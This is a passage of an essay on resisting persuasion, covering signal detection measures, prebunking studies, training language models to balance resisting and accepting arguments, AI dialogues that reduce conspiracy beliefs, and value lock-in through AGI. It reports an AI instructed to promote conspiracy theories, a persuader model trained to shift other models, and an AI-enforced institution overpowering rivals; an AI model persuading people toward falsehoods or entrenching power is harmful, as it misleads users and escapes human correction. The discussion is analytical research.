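A test of any defense against persuasion has to include true claims as well as false ones, because a defense that blocks everything would look perfect if tested only on falsehoods. The bookkeeper's firm, for example, could end payment fraud by never paying anybody. To judge that policy, its managers need to count the genuine suppliers who get paid as well as the frauds they stop.

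Psychologists measure the two kinds of error with signal detection theory. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. An operator could catch more planes by calling more blips planes, but he would also raise more false alarms and be no better at telling planes from static.

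### Discernment and response bias

Suppose each claim a woman hears strikes her as more or less plausible. True claims seem more plausible to her on average, but there is a lot of overlap. She accepts whatever falls above some cut-off. Her discernment, d′, is the distance between the average true claim and the average false one. Her response bias, c, depends on where she puts the cut-off:

d′ = z(true claims accepted) − z(false claims accepted)

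c = −½ × [z(true claims accepted) + z(false claims accepted)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is 0.842. If she can't tell true from false at all, d′ is 0. A positive c means she leans toward rejecting claims, and a negative c means she leans toward accepting them.

Now suppose she takes a course on spotting misinformation:

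| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 80% | 40% | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| After the course | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | +0.29 |

The course's organizers could truthfully advertise that it halved her belief in falsehoods, but it only made her more closed. Her d′ is 1.095 both before the course (0.842 + 0.253) and after it (0.253 + 0.842), so she is no better at telling true from false.

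Whether this helps her depends on how many of the claims she hears are false. If half are, she is right 70% of the time before and after. But Mercier put fake news at no more than 2 or 3% of what circulates on social networks. If 30 claims in every 1,000 are false, the course keeps her from believing 6 falsehoods and 194 truths. That is worthwhile only if believing a falsehood does more than 32 times as much harm as missing a truth. If she heard 1,000 claims from a salesman who lies nine times out of ten, the course would keep her from believing 180 falsehoods and only 20 truths. So a stricter cut-off can make sense for one bad source and still be a mistake for everything she reads.

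Subtracting one percentage from the other without using z-scores can mislead. It works in the example, where the gap is 40 points both times. But someone who accepts 97% of true claims and 78% of false ones also has a d′ of 1.10, with a gap of only 19 points. If he became strict enough to accept 80% and 40%, the gap would grow to 40 points even though his discernment hadn't changed.

The same calculation for the quiz in which Claude and paid humans tried to steer people's answers gives a d′ of about 1.3 with Claude and 1.4 with the humans, and a c of −0.55 with Claude and −0.33 with the humans. Claude was therefore more persuasive mostly because it made people readier to agree, whether it was right or wrong.

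Many people already err toward rejecting claims. In one study in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, participants accepted 46% of true items and 28% of false ones, with an average d′ of 0.52 and c of 0.38. In a second study, they accepted 66% and 24%. In both studies, they rejected true items more often than they accepted false ones, as Mercier would expect. Such people have little to gain from a course that only makes them more suspicious.

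### Psychological inoculation

The most popular training of this kind is psychological inoculation, also called prebunking. The psychologist William McGuire developed the theory behind it in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. A trainer warns people that someone will try to mislead them, then shows them a weak example and explains what is wrong with it. Recent versions teach people to recognize techniques, such as emotional language or fake experts, rather than particular false claims.

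In the online game Bad News, the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The game takes about 15 minutes and covers six manipulation techniques. Go Viral!, a five-minute version about COVID-19, covers three. In early studies, people rated news items before and after playing, and trusted the fake ones less afterwards. Some of those studies left the true items out of the main analysis.

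In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalyzed five papers on the two games, with the true items restored to the analysis. The papers had used seven-point rating scales, and the reanalysis treated each point as a possible cut-off. This gives a discernment score equal to the chance that a person rates a random true item above a random false one, counting ties as half. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discernment, and the woman in the example would score 0.78. Their index of skepticism runs from −1 to +1.

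| Group | People | Discernment before and after | Skepticism before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, famous true items | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| Bad News, obscure true items | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| Tetris, same obscure items | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Go Viral! | 1,771 | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |

Players of both inoculation games became more skeptical, while the change in the Tetris group was small enough to be due to chance. Discernment rose clearly only in the first row. The true items there were about Brexit and Donald Trump's plan for a border wall, which were too well known for a game to make people doubt them. Players had rated these items 6.1 out of 7 before they started. With obscure true items, such as one about Super Bowl ratings, the gain in discernment was no longer statistically significant.

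A training program can even lower discernment if the signs it teaches are weak. Suppose 60% of false posts and 50% of true ones use emotional language, and the woman who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones learns to reject every emotional post. If emotional language is unrelated to her other reasons for believing a post, she will accept 40% of true posts and 16% of false ones. Her d′ falls from 1.10 to 0.74 because emotional language is only 1.2 times as common in false posts as in true ones.

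### The inoculation researchers' reply

Proponents of inoculation answered with a larger analysis of the same kind. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discernment without making people more skeptical across the board.

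That is far more data than the earlier critics had. But Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If the group tends to write fake headlines with obvious warning signs, people could learn to spot those headlines without getting better at spotting real misinformation, and pooling the experiments wouldn't reveal this. He also cites an independent study from 2024 that found people became more skeptical but no more discerning. Even so, the new analysis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works.

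*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people more inclined to judge news false, but no better at telling true news from false. Paying people for accuracy improved their ability to tell the two apart without making them more inclined to judge news false. This suggests that many people can judge news better than they usually bother to.

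*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, offers another defense of inoculation, suggesting that the extra skepticism may be an artifact of studies with more false items than true ones. The test with obscure items in the table had 18 false items and only three true ones, so a player who noticed this would have been right to become stricter. But the Tetris players saw the same 21 items and hardly changed. In an experiment with nine true and nine false items, Go Viral! also made players more skeptical, and Tetris again didn't. The mix of items may exaggerate the effect, but it can't fully explain it.

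The strongest result in favor of Bad News came from India, where 1,002 people became clearly more discerning after playing. However, they all saw one set of headlines before the game and another after, and the second set may have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but swapped the order of the two sets for about half of them. They found no significant change in discernment or skepticism, and their data were about ten times as probable if the game had no effect on discernment as if it had one. But their study was too small to detect a very small gain, and each test had only two true headlines.

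Seabrooke and colleagues think feedback might work better, because players who learn which answers they got wrong see both kinds of error. They cite an experiment with 2,558 people in which some participants did feedback exercises after playing Bad News. Their skepticism rose by 0.16 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 among people who only played the game. Their discernment rose by 0.06, well below the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small. The rival analysis found no significant benefit from feedback.

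### Videos and field campaigns

Video campaigns reach far more people than games do. Before the 2024 European elections, Google and its partners showed prebunking videos to more than 120 million YouTube users. Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues then tested the videos on 19,735 people aged 45 and over in *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026). Each participant watched a video about scapegoating, taking things out of context or personal attacks, or a control video of Lionel Messi's career highlights. Participants then rated how manipulative they found a mix of manipulative posts and ordinary posts on the same topics.

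People who watched the 50-second videos rated manipulative posts as more manipulative and didn't change their ratings of ordinary ones, so their discernment improved. The gains were 0.08 to 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.2 to 0.3 points on the seven-point scale. Two of the three 20-second versions had no detectable effect on this measure.

The experiment also asked which technique each post used, with "None of the above" as the right answer for ordinary posts. On this question, all six videos made people more suspicious of ordinary posts. The long scapegoating video raised correct answers by 0.36 standard deviations for manipulative posts and lowered them by 0.20 for ordinary ones. For the short video on personal attacks, the gain of 0.10 and the loss of 0.09 were nearly equal.

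The larger gains in what Biddlestone and colleagues call technique discernment, up to 0.38, are hard to interpret. This score is the share of manipulative posts a person got right minus the share of ordinary posts they got right. Someone who answered every question correctly would therefore score zero (100 − 100), while someone who saw the relevant technique in every post would get the top score of 100.

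A field study on Instagram has a related problem, because it tested users on a single headline. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) targeted 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34 with a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, then later polled some users about the headline. Among the 806 who answered, 59.6% of the video group recognized the manipulation, compared with 38.2% of the others. The gap of about 21 points was still there five months later.

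That is a remarkably lasting effect for 19 seconds of video. But Instagram allows only one question per poll, and the headline was manipulative, so a person who distrusted every headline would have got it right. In the example at the start of this section, the woman's rejection of false claims rose from 60% to 80%, a gain of 20 points, with no change in discernment. Nothing in the poll rules out the same explanation here. (The groups also weren't fully randomized, and only about 1% of users responded.)

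A more useful measure is whether inoculated people share less misinformation. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to test this with advertisements aimed at 967,640 users of Twitter, now X. They found no meaningful change in what people posted, but only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw an advertisement because of how the platform matched accounts to advertisements, so the study provides very little evidence about whether the video works.

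Inoculation probably improves discernment slightly for some people. In the best large experiment, the improvement was roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Whether inoculation also makes people distrust honest news seems to depend on the training and on how researchers ask the question.

### Language models that resist or accept persuasion

Language models can also be the ones defending against persuasion. A model should keep a correct answer when a user insists on a wrong one, but change its answer when the user points out a real mistake. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal argued that developers have to train for both, and found that training for either alone made models worse at the other.

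Suppose a developer trains a model to resist persuasion using conversations in which the model starts with the right answer and someone argues for a wrong one. Because keeping the original answer is always rewarded, the model can earn the full reward by never changing its mind, without learning anything about arguments.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right on its own. A second model then argues with every answer, making a bad argument when the first model is right and a good one when it is wrong. With invented but plausible numbers, four kinds of training might turn out like this:

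| Training | Gives in to bad arguments | Accepts good arguments | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 60 |
| Resistance only | 0% | 0% | 70 |
| Acceptance only | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| Both | 10% | 60% | 81 |

A developer who tested only resistance would use just the 70 questions that the model initially answered correctly. The model that never changes its answer would score 100% and the one with combined training 90%, so the developer would pick the worse model.

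Combined training adds conversations in which the other side is right. A model that always keeps its answer or always gives in can no longer get a perfect score, so it has to respond to something that differs between conversations where the other side is right and those where it is wrong. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues generated such conversations by having small models argue with one another, then used them to train models of up to 70 billion parameters. The trained models resisted misinformation better and did best overall on tests that mixed good and bad persuasion.

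The trained models also worked better in pairs. When a strong and a weak model without this training discussed trivia or common-sense questions, the pair could perform like either one, depending on which went first. After the training, the stronger model consistently raised the weaker one's performance.

The models in these experiments were much weaker than today's, but the reasoning about what training rewards doesn't depend on their strength. It is harder to tell what the trained models learned, because a model can do well on trivia by giving way when it is unsure of its own answer and standing firm when it is confident, without judging the argument at all. That habit is sensible except when the model is confident in a wrong answer and someone gives a good argument against it.

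### Persuaders who adapt, long relationships and unsettled questions

In nearly all of these tests, the persuasion stays the same whatever the defender does. The Bad News studies, for example, didn't adapt their headlines to people who had played the game. Real persuaders can change their approach, and AI makes this easy. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained one language model to change another's position on disputed claims, rewarding it whenever the listener moved toward its side. The listener model was never updated, so the persuader could keep practicing on it. A model with only 3 billion parameters became about as persuasive as much larger ones.

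The skill also carried over to listeners the persuader hadn't trained on, so a persuader can prepare by practicing on similar defenders. To measure discernment realistically, a developer would finish training the defender, let a persuader practice against it, and then count how many true and false claims the defender accepts.

Most tests are also short. A participant rates a few dozen headlines from strangers, or a model answers a single challenge. The client of the dishonest financial adviser would show excellent discernment for the first ten tips and fail only at the eleventh. The five-month Instagram study lasted longer, but it measured how long people remembered a lesson, not how they treated a source they had come to trust.

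Finally, a tester has to mark each claim as true or false before calculating d′. That works for trivia and for whether a headline is genuine, but there is no agreed answer on whether eating animals is wrong. A tester who used their own opinions as the answer key would be measuring how often people agree with the tester. A tester who instead relied on the US Supreme Court in 1927 would have marked support for compulsory sterilization as correct.

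Testers can measure whether people tell good reasoning from bad in a moral argument, even when nobody knows which conclusion is right. They could write two versions of an argument for giving to charity, one with accurate figures and sound steps and one with a false statistic or a step that doesn't follow, and see whether people find the first more convincing. They could do the same with an argument against giving. Someone who rejected all four versions would be closed, while someone who accepted only the sound ones would be discerning about the reasoning.

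## What closedness costs in learning and moral progress

How much a defender loses by rejecting every argument depends on how many of her beliefs are mistaken and whether argument could have corrected them. Conspiracy theories once seemed impossible to correct this way, because many psychologists thought people held them to meet an emotional need and would ignore evidence. AI made this easier to test because it can respond to the specific evidence each believer offers.

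### Corrections that a closed person misses

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons for about eight minutes, while a control group chatted with it about something else. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group on a 100-point scale, and 27% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint, compared with 2% of the control group. In the second experiment, the difference in belief was 12.3 points.

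When the researchers contacted people from the first experiment two months later, the effect hadn't faded. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. About 1% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, and talking with the AI didn't significantly lower their belief. That group is very small, but the result suggests that people weren't simply giving in to whatever the AI argued.

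In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed parts of the treatment to see which ones mattered. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, but an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8. Neither halving the length of the AI's replies nor telling people beforehand that it would try to change their minds made a detectable difference, though the experiment could have missed a loss of up to about half the effect. With a newer model, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points and a single tailored message by 11.8. So a defender who limits a persuader to one letter, as the councilor does with the developer, can still get most of the correction.

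People with a closed temperament still benefited, but less. In data from the 2024 study, the AI's effect was about 12 points among people one standard deviation below average in open-minded thinking, and about 20 among those one standard deviation above. However, everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part, and someone who refuses the conversation gets no correction from it.

People can correct their beliefs even before much evidence exists. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested AI conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat, and by nearly as much compared with reading a list of the known facts. After the Trump shooting,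 when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI relied more on urging people to wait for evidence. The evidence that this caution carried over to later events was mixed.

### What distrust of the source costs

People can also miss a correction because they distrust whoever offers it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale without a warning, but by 0.86 points, or 28% less, with the strongest warning. Participants who got this warning wrote and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

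The AI argued only for the economists' view, so the experiment measured the drawbacks of distrust but not its benefits. The same warning might have protected people from an AI arguing for the mistaken belief.

Being wary of AI in general can also make people less likely to give up false beliefs. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), 955 people responded about equally well whether they thought they were talking to an AI or an expert. But *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) found that belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they thought it was a human. The same model wrote the messages in both cases, with the same instructions. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may be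 more cautious about health, or that they have become warier of AI since the earlier study.

### When listening is worth the risk

An AI told to promote conspiracy theories changed people's beliefs about as much as one told to refute them, so listening can do as much harm as good. But when Costello and colleagues revealed the deception to participants and had a second AI correct the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Anyone who had closed their mind after the first conversation would have kept the false belief.

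A simple instruction to use only accurate arguments also helped. Without it, standard GPT-4o raised belief in the theories by 11.9 points when arguing for them and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against them. With it, the figures were 4.6 and 11.0. Suppose someone is unsure about a false theory and doesn't know which side an AI will take. Without the instruction, the conversation will on average make her beliefs more accurate if the AI is at least 48% likely to argue against the theory. With the instruction, 30% is enough. Whether listening is likely to help her therefore depends partly on the developers' instructions to the AI, which she usually can't see.

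Refusing to listen may put a person at a disadvantage against those who do listen, even if listening is risky. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people who distrust very capable AI systems will move more slowly and lose out to people who trust them, much as constraints on employees slow a company down. The essay offers no data, but the mechanism is plausible, and it applies even when trusting the systems is unwise.

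Suppose one firm follows its AI's advice immediately and makes $1 million a year, while a rival checks everything and makes $500,000. Each year there is a 10% chance that bad advice costs the trusting firm $10 million. The trusting firm therefore makes nothing on average, so checking is the better policy. But there is a 59% chance that nothing goes wrong for five years, which would put the trusting firm $2.5 million ahead, and by then it may have bought its rival. The cautious firm can reduce this disadvantage by checking only the decisions that could ruin it.

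### Stubborn groups and distrustful groups

Closedness can also help a group learn, even when it makes an individual member less accurate. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this with a model of scientists who share their results. Each chooses between an old method whose success rate everyone knows and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever method they think is better, then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and their neighbors'.

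Suppose a new treatment cures 60% of patients and the old one cures 50%. The first doctor to try the new treatment gives it to ten patients. There is a 17% chance that four or fewer recover, which would make it look worse than the old one. If every doctor hears about that result and goes back to the old treatment, nobody will collect the data that would show their mistake. But if one stubborn doctor gives the new treatment to another hundred patients, there is a 97% chance that more than half of them will recover.

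Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had suspected that bacteria cause ulcers, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any in the stomach, and most researchers dropped the idea for decades. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and later won a Nobel Prize for their work. If a few more researchers had ignored the 1954 study, patients might have had antibiotics much sooner.

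In Zollman's models, a group can keep an unpopular idea under consideration by limiting who hears whose results or by including people with very strong opinions. Either method can help, but using both can prolong disagreement so much that the group never settles on the right answer. Zollman concludes that groups need disagreement that lasts for a while and then ends. The benefit of limiting communication also depends heavily on the details of the model, and a real community has trouble knowing which details match its situation.

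Stubborn people in these models still give other people's evidence its full weight, so enough of it will eventually change their minds. The philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall changed that assumption in *Scientific Polarization* (2017). In their model, people are less sure that evidence is sound if it comes from someone whose opinion is far from their own. If the gap between two people's probabilities is d, and m measures how strongly disagreement breeds distrust, the listener's confidence in the evidence is

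1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is how likely she thought the evidence was before anyone reported it. If d × m is 0, she accepts the evidence completely. If d × m is 1 or more, her confidence stays at P(E), so she learns nothing from the report.

Suppose a doctor is 40% sure that a new treatment is better, and that m is 2. A colleague reports a good result, which has a 60% chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 30% chance if it isn't. If she trusted the report completely, her confidence would rise to 57%. It rises only to 49% if the colleague is 65% sure the treatment is better, and stays at 40% if he is 90% sure.

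Distrusting people in proportion to how much they disagree with you can split a community permanently. In one model, doctors who favor a new treatment keep using it, see good results and become nearly certain that it works. The skeptics don't use it, so they depend on those doctors for evidence. But as the believers grow more certain, the gap between the groups widens until the skeptics ignore the believers altogether. This happens even though everybody in the model reports honestly and wants the right answer. A defender therefore has a reason to base distrust on a source's record rather than on how much she disagrees with it.

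### Whether arguments improve morals

Moral mistakes are harder to detect than medical ones, because there is no equivalent of checking how many patients recover. John Stuart Mill thought this made open discussion essential. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who was as wise and conscientious as any ruler of his time but still persecuted Christians.

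One reply is that fallible people still have to act on their beliefs. Mill agreed, but he distinguished between trusting a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it and assuming it is true in order to prevent its refutation. He thought our best-supported beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded".

Mill was writing about silencing other people. Someone who stops listening leaves everyone else free to argue, and may be able to rely on their scrutiny, as Alexander relies on archaeology professors. Relying on others works less well for her own values, because if she has promised to spend her life on a cause, perhaps nobody else is checking whether the cause is worth a lifetime.

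Mill's argument also assumes that discussion corrects moral mistakes, and many scholars doubt that it does much. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah looks at the end of dueling in Britain, foot-binding in China and the Atlantic slave trade. People had long known the main arguments against these practices. Appiah thinks the practices ended because people's sense of honor changed. Chinese reformers, for example, came to think foot-binding made their country look ridiculous to the rest of the world.

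Others emphasize interests. The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less valuable, though Seymour Drescher later replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament abolished it. Contact between groups also usually reduces prejudice, as the psychologists Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp found in 2006 when they pooled more than 500 studies.

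The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell combine some of these explanations in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that people extend moral concern to outsiders more readily when they feel safe from disease, violence and scarcity, because they are then freer to examine and revise their moral rules. This seems more plausible than saying that arguments explain all moral progress or none of it, and it would explain why an argument can circulate for a century before it has much effect.

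If arguments matter less than Mill thought, a group loses less by refusing to hear them. But many closed groups also block other sources of moral progress. Members who think outsiders are corrupt won't feel ashamed when outsiders criticize them, and members who never meet outsiders won't learn to like them.

Self-binding can also speed up moral change. A Chinese family that stopped binding its daughters' feet risked leaving them unable to marry. Reformers set up societies whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each promise made it safer for the next family to join. These families restricted their own later choices so that they could escape a custom.

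### Teaching the ethics of eating meat

In an experiment published in 2020, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether moral argument changes behavior. They assigned 1,332 students in four large university classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and met for a 50-minute discussion.

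Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. The share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others.

That is roughly one meat purchase in seven, after a single article and less than an hour of discussion. The receipts are better evidence than students' own accounts of what they ate, but they came from one university and covered only food bought on campus. The experiment can't show whether the argument, the video or talking to other students caused the change. In a later study by the same three philosophers, students' opinions changed about as much without the video as with it, which makes the video a less likely explanation.

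This is moral progress only if eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, which can't be determined from the receipts. A clever defense of eating meat might have raised purchases just as easily. The woman who gave up meat at twenty protected herself from such a defense when she asked her partner to ignore any reasons she later gave for eating it again. If she had made the same arrangement at nineteen to keep herself eating meat, she would have shut out the argument that changed her mind.

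### Making values permanent

So far, people who closed their minds have usually been able to reopen them, and those who didn't eventually died and others took their place. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that advanced technology could remove both safeguards. People might learn to edit their own beliefs and preferences precisely, which would be easiest for digital minds. A religious zealot could then make himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence.

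Moderate people might do this too. MacAskill expects communities to pressure people to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever views the community finds repugnant. Someone could also choose a preference that would be hard to undo, such as wanting to obey a teacher and wanting to keep that desire. If medicine also stopped aging, the same people could hold power with the same values indefinitely. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend partly on new generations growing up without too much pressure to share their elders' views. If parents could choose their children's values, that might no longer happen.

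Institutions could become just as permanent. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work people can, would make it possible to preserve values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An institution trains an AI to understand and want to enforce a set of values. Digital copies with error correction can keep that AI unchanged, and storing them in many places protects them from accidents.
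2. Other AI systems do the institution's work, so it no longer depends on people who may have different aims.
3. Those systems may drift as they learn. When a hard question comes up, the institution restarts the original AI, tells it what it needs to know and asks for its judgment.
4. If the institution is also powerful enough to stop rivals from arming themselves, very little on Earth could overthrow it.

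The claim is that this is feasible, not that anyone should do it. The third step is the most relevant to persuasion. The restarted AI is like a Ulysses who has never heard the Sirens' song, and the institution can restart it whenever it wants advice. But somebody has to tell the AI what has happened since, and a persuader can influence what that person says.

### Dai's objection and Finnveden's reply

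Wei Dai objected that fixing a value doesn't protect it from bad arguments about what it requires. Suppose a civilization permanently commits to maximizing pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an apparently convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument depends on a reasoning flaw common throughout the civilization, and the new arrangement actually produces something else. The civilization rebuilds itself to produce that instead of pleasure, believing it is keeping its commitment.

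A promise never to eat beef would have protected the vegetarian from the rancher's argument about field mice. Dai considers the equivalent for the civilization, which is to commit to one specific design for producing pleasure. But that design may already be flawed, and the civilization could never replace it. A bad argument could also still mislead the civilization about how to get as much of the design as possible.

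Finnveden broadly agreed. He thought a civilization could make its reasoning more reliable by repeating it under different conditions and having many different people and AI systems review each argument. He guessed that competent civilizations that wanted the right answer would probably find it, at least where a right answer is well defined. He was more pessimistic about those strongly attached to their current views.

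He also described how a civilization could block dangerous arguments altogether. Most of its AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on engineering, and none would do anything like philosophy. He said this seemed like a bad idea. Dai doubted that anyone could separate engineering from philosophy so neatly, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. He also thought that feasibility mattered less than how much value would be lost. If the only way to fix a civilization's values would lose 99% of the future's potential value, it would matter little that the method worked.

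Dai's objection seems right about fixing values in the hope of avoiding further thought. It is weaker against an institution that expects to keep thinking, but that institution still has to protect its thinking from persuaders.

### Keeping revision possible

A commitment with an expiry date lapses unless someone renews it. Canada's constitution lets a legislature override certain rights for at most five years at a time, so an override can't continue indefinitely without an election. The clause in the US Constitution that protected the import of slaves expired in 1808, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. The expiry date didn't help the people traders had brought over in the meantime, but a permanent clause would have been much worse.

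Expiry dates also give a persuader repeated chances. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a value is mistaken. Each review has a 50% chance of correcting a mistaken value, and a smaller chance of wrongly dropping a sound one. If the defender never readopts a value she has dropped, the chance that she ends up in the wrong is:

| Number of reviews | If a review wrongly drops a sound value 5% of the time | If a persuader raises that to 15% |
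|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| One | 18.5% | 25.5% |
| Two | 14.3% | 26.9% |
| Three | 13.7% | 30.8% |
| Five | 16.8% | 39.9% |

Three reviews are best in the first case and one in the second. With a strong persuader, five reviews are worse than none. Frequent reviews would be safer if the defender could readopt a dropped value, which is a good reason to avoid irreversible steps after dropping a value.

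Temporary commitments can also fail by becoming permanent, which Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is sure of staying in power for ten years could use that time to secure another twenty, and use those to secure forty. An expiry date therefore offers little protection if the people who benefit from the commitment decide whether to renew it, or can influence those who do.

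Review by many independent reasoners deals with a different weakness. If each of nine reviewers has a 15% chance of wrongly dropping a sound value, and their errors are independent, a majority will do so less than 1% of the time. But if they all share the flaw that a persuader exploits, the chance stays at 15%, and adding more reviewers won't lower it. The reviewers need different backgrounds and should reach their first judgments before talking to one another. Some should also see the argument only in writing, so that the persuader can't adapt it to each of them.

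Copies of one AI system would make poor reviewers for this purpose, no matter how many there were. Even different systems may share mistakes if they learned from the same data. Dai hopes that people will one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI systems free of such flaws, but he says he doesn't know how to argue that this is feasible.
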